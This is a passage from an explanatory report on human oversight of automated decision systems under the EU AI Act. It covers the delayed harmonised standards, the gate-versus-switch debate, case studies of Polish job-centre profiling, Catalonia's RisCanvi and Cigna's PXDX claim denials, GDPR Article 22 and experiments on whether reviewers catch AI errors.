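| How much one overseer can handle | "Overload and conflict"; "Review of oversight assignments" |
| Whether overseers resist automation bias or merely know about it | "Testing for automation bias" |
| How much a provider may leave to the deployer | Conditions for deployer-implemented measures; "Limitations on residual risk" |
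| What makes two biometric checks separate | "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms" |

A heading gives a clause's topic but not how strict it is. "Reaction timeframe" could introduce a duty to calculate how many seconds an overseer has and prove that people can act in that time, or only a duty to write something down about timing. The list is still encouraging, because testing for automation bias would go beyond the awareness in Article 14(4)(b), and a clause on overload is at least relevant to Birch's 240 cases a day.

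The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Going by the headings, approval of every decision is not a general category. It appears only in the part on biometric identification, where the provider must use technical means to prevent the release of matches that nobody has reviewed. The draft also has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, so a provider would need to consider whether one "cancel" button satisfies all three.

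According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It can therefore improve the instructions Birch receives, but an inspector will not be able to tell from the standard alone whether Birch follows them.

The logging standard may help with that. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft of Part 1, requires systems to record events automatically, partly so that deployers can monitor the systems. For remote biometric identification, the records also cover the people involved in the review. Where a harm is irreversible, the provider must plan to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, on a Commission discussion forum, Phiri asked whether an organisation can demonstrate what its oversight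 looked like or only that it took place. Records of this kind would let it demonstrate what the oversight looked like. If the loan software logged when an officer opened each application, an inspector could see within minutes how many refusals went out with the file unopened.

The standard is late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They assigned small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts. They also allowed publication without a final formal vote if the vote after public comment was positive, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

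The British comment period on Part 3 opened at the end of July 2026, and in Germany DIN took comments until 7 October. The committee has to address these comments before it can publish the standard. In late October the European Parliament still described all the standards for high-risk systems, except one on quality management, as under development. The standards distributor iTeh lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for Part 1, which went out for comment two months before Part 3. If the oversight standard appears at about the same time or later, suppliers will have roughly six months or less to apply it before Article 14 takes effect for most listed uses.

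Speeding up the process makes it less open, because the final vote was a chance for national bodies to object to the finished text. Companies that sell AI have an obvious interest in what that text requires. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has been looking into how the Commission ensures that the process is transparent and inclusive (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that industry involvement could weaken the constraints on AI agents. They also think the Act's oversight duties are badly suited to agents.

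The draft international standard ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), offers guidance on human control and monitoring to organisations of every type, so a deployer such as Birch could use it directly. The comment period ended on 16 February 2026, and the standard was still under development in July. It contains no requirements, and following it would not give a company the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

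### The delay of 2026

Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the earlier date. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Article 26 follows the same timetable. Until then, Birch can keep its "confirm" button without breaching either article.

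The regulation attributes the delay partly to late standards and partly to member states being slow to set up the bodies that will supervise and assess AI systems. According to its recitals, these problems together had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real", although the EU presented them as simplification, and thinks the EU has only gained time. Raposo had argued earlier that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. William Fry, an Irish law firm, agrees that the main duties have barely changed but finds the delay defensible, because the EU was not yet equipped to enforce them.

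Raposo is right about oversight in particular. The amended Act leaves Article 14 unchanged, so it lists the same five abilities and still gives no numbers. The Omnibus did change which systems the rules cover, so it would be too harsh to say it fixed nothing. It narrowed the definition of a safety component so that functions such as user assistance or convenience no longer count. It also moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendments, explains that the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules instead.

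Whether the extra time was worthwhile depends mainly on the standard. If suppliers get a demanding standard in mid-2027 and build to it, the people these systems assess may be better protected than they would have been in August 2026, when companies would have had to guess what "effectively" meant. If the standard is delayed again, the duties will start without it. In the meantime, applicants for loans and jobs must wait sixteen months longer for protection that the legislators had already agreed they needed.

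### A person in every decision, or a person who can step in

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many lawyers read it as calling for a person in each decision. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that well-organised monitoring under Article 14, by someone with the power to intervene, may protect people better than this would.

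They first replace the picture of a loop with a causal test. A person is a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is a switch if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. For example, if a lender sends a refusal letter only after an officer clicks "confirm", the officer is a gate, however carelessly they click. If the lender sends the letter at five o'clock unless an officer objects, the officer is a switch.

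Baum and Laux call the gate "human-in-the-loop" and the switch "human-on-the-loop". The expert group's definition of "human-in-the-loop" required only the capability to intervene in every decision, so the officer with the five o'clock deadline would be in the loop under the guidelines but on the loop for Baum and Laux. Two companies could therefore use the same term in their policies for arrangements with opposite results when the officer is off sick.

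A rule that requires a person's approval before a decision takes effect is easy to satisfy with someone who approves without scrutiny. Birch's officers are necessary for every refusal, but they provide hardly any oversight. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system consciously and intervene when necessary, and is in a position to do so, in order to reduce its risks substantially. Being part of the decision chain doesn't give anyone that preparation. On their account, Article 22 is about whether a person took part, while the word "effectively" in Article 14 is about whether the person could make a difference. The European Data Protection Supervisor similarly warns that merely adding a human is unlikely to prevent harm.

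There are still good reasons to prefer a gate. If the person acting as a gate does nothing, nothing happens, whereas a busy or distracted person acting as a switch lets the mistake through. For a decision to stop someone's benefits, that difference could matter more than a well-designed dashboard. Monitoring is also hard. Baum and Laux themselves cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which observed that automation often leaves people with a more demanding task and less practice at it. Someone watching a system that is nearly always right has to stay alert without the engagement of making the decisions.

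Some decisions may also need a person for reasons unrelated to error rates. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which the Dutch data protection authority opened for comment, advises that the more a responsible decision relies on human insight, experience or intuition, the less appropriate it may be to leave it to an algorithm alone. It gives the example of a civil servant who once assessed a family's finances by talking with them at home. A remote supervisor who monitors totals cannot replace that visit. The text also warns that debating human intervention can distract from whether to use an algorithm for the decision at all.

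Timing also limits the case for monitoring. Baum and Laux distinguish overseers who watch in real time, those who review decisions afterwards, and those who set limits in advance and revise them from experience. Only real-time overseers can protect the applicant whose case is being decided. In emergency braking, nobody can react quickly enough, so adjusting the system's sensitivity in advance may be the only option.

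The comparison is also a little unfair because it sets a good switch against a bad gate. Alder's officers also act as a gate, and with twenty minutes and the full application they may catch more errors than anyone watching a dashboard. Baum and Laux claim only that good monitoring "may" do better, and their argument is conceptual, not based on measured results. The Act also doesn't choose between the two approaches as neatly as they do. The two-person check in Article 14(5) is a gate, since nobody may act on a match until both reviewers have confirmed it, and the legislators put it under human oversight.

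Often the same person has to do both jobs. A loan officer who approves each refusal is also the person best placed to notice that the system is going wrong, but may have come to assess applications the way the system does. Baum and Laux describe a similar problem in intensive care, where a clinician who has worked for years with an early-warning system may have absorbed its criteria for which patients are in danger. The clinician can still overrule an alert, but their judgement is no longer fully independent of the system they are supposed to check.

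They suggest two remedies. The organisation can spread oversight over several levels, so that one person checks individual decisions, another looks for patterns across them, and a third verifies that both are following the rules. It can also design the system to show officers where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Alder already does part of the first, since an analyst compares refusals across groups each month. For the second, it could have officers assess a sample of applications before they see the score, and then show them where they disagreed with the system.

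## Reviewers who could overrule the system

Polish job centres, Catalan prisons and the American health insurer Cigna have all used software whose results staff could reject. The programs were simpler than most of what people now call AI, since they added up points or compared codes with a list. But they ran for years and affected many people. Outsiders also learned something about how often staff disagreed with the software or how long staff spent on each case.

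### Profiling in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer and entered the answers. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and the total decided the person's profile and therefore what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in II and 33% in III.

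The clerk had just spoken to the person, so was well placed to notice an odd result, but not to explain it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the government kept the scoring rules secret. HIIG adds that the rules made it hard to change someone's profile. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes the tool as supposedly neutral and purely technical. A clerk who saw it that way would have had little reason to question its results.

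Clerks reportedly changed fewer than 1% of the profiles. This figure may understate their influence, because they also entered the answers. A clerk who disliked a result could have entered a different one of the 22 obstacles to try to change it, and nobody would have counted that as an override.

The profiling ended in 2019 after a legal challenge, not because of the clerks' corrections. Poland's human rights commissioner brought the challenge, and in June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, rather than a ministerial regulation, should have set out which data the job centres could use.

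### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi ("risk change") since 2009. It estimates the risk that an inmate will harm themselves, be violent in prison, break the terms of a leave, reoffend, or reoffend violently. Staff consult it when they decide on leave, transfers and parole. The short version uses 10 factors and the full version uses 43, including the inmate's history of violence, relatives' criminal records and impulsivity.

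The reviewers have far more information than the Polish clerks had. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, describes how a team that includes a lawyer, a psychologist, an educator and a social worker records evidence for each factor, such as the results of drug tests. A validator, usually the team's manager or a specially accredited specialist, leads the final assessment and is responsible for its quality. The team repeats the assessment every six months, so its members don't have to decide in seconds.

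Validators still rarely disagree with the result. *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* (AlgorithmWatch, 2021) quotes the Catalan official Jordi Camps as saying that the validator's assessment matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". Other accounts put the rate of disagreement at about 3%, which is consistent with his estimate. Both figures are about the risk level, not the parole decision, which other officials make and judges can review. A board could accept that someone is high-risk and still release them.

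Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) is an audit of the algorithm that the Catalan government commissioned. The full version of the algorithm had labelled as high-risk about 28% of the people who went on to reoffend violently and about 10% of those who did not. In the audit's data, 6.76% of released inmates reoffended violently. If that share also holds for people assessed with the full version, the tool would label about 111 of every 1,000 people as high-risk, and only 19 of these would reoffend violently. It would miss another 49 people who would do so.

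The validators were not necessarily wrong to leave the other 92 labels unchanged. A high-risk label means that someone is more likely than others to reoffend, so it can be reasonable even if they never do. A better test would check whether people whose level a validator changed later reoffended at a rate closer to that of the new level or the old one. The audit's summary makes eight recommendations, including a new predictive model, publication of the code, and a report on accuracy and bias at least every six months, but none covers this check.

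Incentives probably discourage validators from lowering a risk level. The authorities created RisCanvi after public alarm in 2007 over the release of people convicted of serious crimes, and an official who lowers a level will have to explain that decision if the person reoffends. Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias and pressure to be cautious have led professionals to set aside their own judgement, which makes the oversight duty in the EU AI Act ineffective in practice. The duty may not apply, since Martínez Garay thinks the current version of RisCanvi does not meet the Act's definition of AI.

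Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, views it more favourably. In a profile published by ICREA, a Catalan research institution, he says it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If he is right, officials who overrode it more often might keep more people in prison.

The people who set the cut-off points may have more influence than any validator. One of RisCanvi's creators, Antonio Andrés Pueyo, told Euronews (2024) that those in charge can change these points so that prisons release more people or fewer. Such a change affects thousands of assessments but does not appear in the override rate.

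RisCanvi was still in use in February 2025, and the government planned to update the algorithm within the year, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). The study it covers found that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. Some had never had one and others had one that was more than six months old, so human review of the scores could not help any of them.

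### Cigna's claim reviews

Cigna's PXDX system compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of the conditions for which the company accepts it, and turns down the claim if the two don't match. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna sent the rejections to its medical directors to sign.

In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PXDX in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing the patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said a batch of fifty took ten seconds.

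At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials come to 100 hours of work. The monthly totals alone rule out a proper review. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Even at the two minutes per case that the lender Birch allows its loan officers, reviewing them would have taken over 4,000 hours, roughly what twelve people work in two months.

The doctors had the authority to approve a claim, but Cigna gave them little reason to use it. They received a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had handled. Processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the tests themselves. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team designed the system, said that PXDX cases were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". He defended this, arguing that Cigna had a right to refuse these claims and that reviewing each one by hand would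 be inefficient.

Muney also pointed out that patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

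Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings and that, because the review comes after treatment, nobody goes without care. That is a fair point about care, but a patient whose claim is rejected can still have to pay the bill.

ProPublica reported that a congressional inquiry followed, in which Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna about PXDX. For comparison, her letter noted that about 80% of appeals succeeded when Cigna refused to authorise treatment in advance. If PXDX denials were similar, she wrote, patients were paying for care that their insurance should cover. The share of all PXDX denials that were wrong could still be much lower than 80%, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna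 members also sued in California, where insurers must review claims in a "thorough, fair, and objective" way. Cigna answered that it uses technology to verify codes. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead.

### What override rates and review times can show

Suppose a system produces 1,000 results, of which 20 are wrong, and its reviewers change 20 results. The override rate and the error rate are both 2%. The table shows how very different reviews could produce these seemingly reassuring figures.

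| Which results the reviewers changed | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong ones | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten wrong and ten right | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Only right ones | 0 | 20 | 40 |

If each result has only two possible values, such as "pay" and "refuse", review leaves *e* + *k* − 2*c* errors, where *e* is the number of errors at the start, *k* the number of changes and *c* the number of correct changes. Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the changes are correct. In the last row, the organisation would have made fewer errors without reviewers.

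To find out which row it is in, an organisation has to check the results that reviewers left alone as well as those they changed. It need not check every unchanged result. If all 20 errors are still among the 980 unchanged results, a random sample of 200 has about a 99% chance of including at least one. Whoever checks the sample should decide each case before seeing the system's answer, or they may defer to it as the reviewers did.

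Reviewers can't have corrected more results than they changed, so a low override rate limits how many mistakes they could have fixed. If the Polish system had given one person in ten the wrong profile, clerks who changed fewer than 1% of profiles would have corrected less than a tenth of the mistakes. The one-in-ten figure is hypothetical, and a real one would be hard to get, because whether someone belongs in profile II or profile III depends partly on what the government thinks unemployed people deserve.

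Review times are useful mainly when they are very short. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but an officer who has a file open for twenty minutes may not be reading it.

Organisations should not simply aim for more overrides. In the US, officers who supervise offenders can override the risk level that a tool assigns. *Risk Assessment Overrides* reports that these overrides did not improve prediction. Setting a minimum override rate could easily make matters worse, because reviewers who found too few real errors would have to change correct results to reach it.

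### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), the most influential critique of these arrangements, examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts on oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most of the evidence is against all three approaches, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

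Some of his evidence comes from laboratory experiments and some from practice, where people sometimes trust a system too much and sometimes override it wrongly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several parts of the US, judges often rejected a tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

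Green concludes from this that promising human oversight can make it easier to adopt a bad system and harder to hold its owners responsible. An agency wants to use an algorithm that critics consider inaccurate or unjust. It promises that a person will make the final decision, which reassures legislators and the public enough for the agency to go ahead. The person then fails to catch the algorithm's errors. When somebody is harmed, the agency and its supplier can blame that person, who had no say in buying or designing the system.

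Green gives the example of Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said the technology had not failed, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A better detective might have prevented the arrest, but the chief decided to rely on such an inaccurate system.

Green also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score that never changes a sentence has no purpose, and if it does change some sentences, the defendant's protection depends on the judge knowing when to ignore it.

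Green would instead require an agency to explain in writing, before it uses an algorithm, why one is appropriate for the decision at all. Some uses should be off limits however accurate the system is, and Green mentions police facial recognition, which many critics want to ban. For other uses, the algorithm's role should depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is poor. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is good, it could make most of the decision, and too much human involvement might even lower the quality of the result.

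If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would have to show by experiment that they can do what it expects of them, and keep monitoring them afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

Cigna's arrangement would have failed the first stage, since no experiment could show that doctors catch mistakes in files they don't open. The Polish case also fits Green's argument well. Years of review by clerks changed very little, and the profiling ended only because of a constitutional challenge.

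One reply to Green is that he has shown how badly oversight often works, which is weaker evidence about what well-prepared overseers could do. Baum and Laux count someone as an overseer only if they are ready and able to intervene effectively, and Cigna's doctors would not qualify. Green accepts part of this reply. He says it is an open question how well human oversight could work at best, and he thinks it may help if people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer. He also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff had overridden many of the tool's errors. His evidence justifies requiring agencies to prove that their oversight works, but it does not justify concluding that oversight will never work.

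Another reply is that a departure from a risk score isn't necessarily a mistake. A judge has to consider more than the risk the tool estimates, so some detentions that look like bad overrides may reflect a different view of what matters. This is a reasonable defence of judicial discretion in general, but it doesn't justify treating Black and white defendants with the same score differently.

The proposal may also have the fault that Green finds in human oversight, because a council that approves a long technical report without understanding it gives a system more legitimacy than a clerk could. Institutional review is slow, too. Dribia audited RisCanvi between late 2022 and the autumn of 2023, and in that time every inmate would have come up for assessment at least once. So someone still has to be able to correct an individual result when it is produced. Green does not propose to remove that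 person, and the requirement to test oversight before relying on it seems worth having even without the public vote.

### Humanwashing

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, apply Green's complaint about false reassurance to the phrase "human in the loop". They define humanwashing by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. A humanwasher mentions a person to put a system in the best possible light, without saying whether that person makes any difference.

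They think the word "loop" is part of the problem. In early work on remotely controlled machines, sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back, so a human controller really was in a loop. Keeping a colleague "in the loop", however, only means keeping them informed. Decisions about loans or insurance claims usually have no path for sending instructions back, so calling the reviewer a "human in the loop" suggests control when the reviewer may only be receiving information.

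Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person has and what evidence supports it. If the person has no evident effect on the decisions, they consider the description likely to be humanwashing. A Cigna denial letter with a doctor's signature is a very clear case. RisCanvi is harder to classify, because the validators' effect is not evident from a 95% agreement rate, yet they and their teams supply all the information the tool uses to calculate its scores. The paper reports no new measurements, but Wilson and colleagues plan to survey and observe people who do this work and to examine how often they override the system.

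They also notice that companies can benefit legally from vague claims of human involvement. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that a human was involved. They see a similar weakness in data protection law.

### Nominal reviewers under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. An organisation might hope to avoid these requirements by having someone approve each automated decision without reviewing it.

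Regulators have tried to prevent rubber-stamping. Green quotes 2018 guidance in which the EU's data protection authorities required oversight to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant information. The British regulator likewise wrote that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a human has rubber-stamped it. Under this guidance, Cigna's process would count as automated in Europe despite the doctors' signatures. In a 2025 consultation text on meaningful human intervention, the Dutch data protection authority also describes practical obstacles for reviewers, such as time pressure or an unclear screen.

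In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and she wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If the Court of Justice had accepted SCHUFA's argument, perhaps neither company would have had to explain the score, because the agency would not have made the decision and the bank would not have known the method.

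The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal reviewer, since the law can now apply to the score before the reviewer sees it. It may also affect some public bodies. In 2021 the law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 had "a big hole" for cases like RisCanvi, whose result influences the prison administration without binding it. Inmates find it very difficult to contest a score because judges treat the administration as the decision-maker. The court's reasoning in SCHUFA would narrow this gap, but the case concerned the GDPR, and a separate EU directive covers much of the data used in criminal justice.

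The court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as drawing strongly on it, and a lender's override rate alone can't show whether its officers do so. One way to test this would be to give officers the same applications with different scores and count how many of their decisions change.

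## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Outsiders who study reviewers at work seldom know which of the system's results were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can choose the advice that reviewers receive and compare the resulting decisions. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, ran such an experiment on hiring and lending, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). They tested an assumption behind both the Ethics Guidelines and Article 14 of the AI Act: that people who are free to reject a system's advice will keep it from discriminating. They did not apply either text.

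### Fair and discriminatory advice

In February 2023 the team recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants for jobs and loans. For the job, each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, completing 61 sums on average. For the loan, a lender advanced each applicant 100 points, a project turned them into 300, and the applicant decided how much to repay. Applicants could keep everything, but they repaid 108 points on average.

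The team used these results to train four AI models, two for each task. The fair models predicted an applicant's performance from age, education, income and an "interview score", which came from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The discriminatory models, which the team also calls generic, used gender and nationality as well. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

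Between June and August 2023, 1,411 professionals, half from human resources and half from banking, each chose between two applicants twelve times. The team had 460 decide alone, and gave 474 advice from a fair model and 477 advice from a discriminatory one. Everyone saw the same six facts about each applicant. Those with advice also saw the model's grade for each fact and an overall grade, and could choose either applicant. The team told them whether their model used gender and nationality, and warned those with the discriminatory model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Professionals earned more if they picked applicants who did more sums or repaid more, and applicants earned a bonus only if someone picked them.

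The professionals made little use of the advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than by chance. They followed the fair and the discriminatory models equally often.

| Average result | No AI | Fair model | Discriminatory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the applicants whom bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
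| Points repaid by the applicants whom the model recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums done by the applicants whom recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums done by the applicants whom the model recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals picked no better than chance. The AI's advice did not improve their choices, although they would have earned more by following it. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the team had no separate group of applicants to test its models on.

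The advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals on average favoured women and Germans. Fair advice removed the gap between men and women, but German professionals continued to prefer German applicants. Discriminatory advice made professionals more likely to choose men and less likely to choose Italians.

The team describes the shift towards men in two ways. They write in one passage of the report that discriminatory advice reduced an existing bias against men, and in their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, that it produced discrimination against women. Their breakdown by gender partly explains the difference, since male professionals clearly switched from favouring women to favouring men, while the effect on female professionals was weaker.

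In this experiment, professionals rejected nearly half of the system's strongest recommendations, but this did not prevent discrimination, because they were not rejecting the advice for being discriminatory. Their own preferences, recorded beforehand, influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. An office with a similar rejection rate could therefore seem to have vigorous oversight without preventing discrimination.

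That last result eases the worry that a fair system could help a prejudiced manager to discriminate more precisely, since the JRC team found no sign of this. Suppose a manager hires a man unless the woman is at least two points better. If an accurate system rates her 7 and him 6, he gets the job. Without the system, the manager might have misjudged them as 8 and 5 and hired her.

Thirteen of the professionals later gave interviews, and seven of them joined group workshops. They generally put their employer's interests first rather than challenge its norms, and some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." They thought they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances and soft skills, and doubted that it could rate an interview. They also wanted guidance on when to override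 a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

The interviewees were volunteers explaining their decisions afterwards, so their reasons may not explain why the other professionals acted as they did. In the questionnaire, professionals rated the discriminatory models just as fair as the fair ones, despite the warning, and those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. An organisation therefore can't find out how its overseers behave just by asking them.

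In this experiment, the discriminatory models were also the more accurate ones, so the professionals had a financial reason to follow them. Their task was to pick the most productive applicant, and nobody paid them to prevent discrimination. Many employers create the same conflict of incentives, but a company that rewarded staff for spotting unfair recommendations might get better results.

### People, AI and both together

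The JRC's professionals did worse than the AI would have done alone, which is a common result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. To compare results across different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues converted the differences in performance into standard deviations (Hedges' *g*).

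On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The professionals in the JRC study, by contrast, gained nothing from the AI.

The most important factor was who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments shows the difference well, because the AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks:

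| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, oversight will be hardest in the tasks where organisations most want to use AI, those it already does better than their staff.

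The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 when people chose between set options, as a loan officer does, but gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types probably isn't.

Newer models have not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed mistakes the agents made.

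These averages only partly measure oversight. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they prevent a few disasters. To judge a reviewer, an organisation needs to know which errors they catch and what else they change.

### Ability and readiness to object

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer objects to 40% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. The reviewer catches 20 errors and overturns 95 correct results, so about one objection in six (20 of 115) is justified. If each output is a yes or no, the organisation ends up with 125 wrong results instead of 50, because the reviewer missed 30 errors and introduced 95.

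A reviewer might be bad at recognising errors or too quick to object. Signal detection theory separates the two by assuming that every output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, and that wrong outputs arouse more on average. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs, the distance between the two averages measures how well the reviewer can tell them apart. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the standard definition of *d′* as this distance in standard deviations. A reviewer with a *d′* of zero can't tell right outputs from wrong ones.

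In the example, *d′* = *z*(0.40) − *z*(0.10) = −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03, where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The table compares this reviewer with three others who check the same 1,000 outputs.

| Reviewer | *d′* | Objects to wrong outputs | Objects to right outputs | Errors caught | Correct results overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 1.03 | 10% | 1% | 5 | 10 | 55 |
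| The example | 1.03 | 40% | 10% | 20 | 95 | 125 |
| Eager | 1.03 | 80% | 43% | 40 | 405 | 415 |
| More able | 2.90 | 80% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 29 |

The first three reviewers are equally able and differ only in their threshold. Telling the reviewer in the example to be more critical might turn them into the eager reviewer, who catches 20 more errors but overturns 310 more correct results. Only the more able reviewer leaves fewer errors than the system made. Better information or training might make a reviewer more able.

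*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the example, review does more good than harm only if missing an error is more than 4.75 times as bad as overturning a correct result (95 ÷ 20). An organisation can reduce the harm from overturning correct results by sending objections to another reviewer before anything changes.

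The result also depends on how often the system is wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the same reviewer would catch 200 errors and overturn only 50 correct outputs. A reviewer who helps with a mediocre system may therefore do more harm than good after the supplier improves it.

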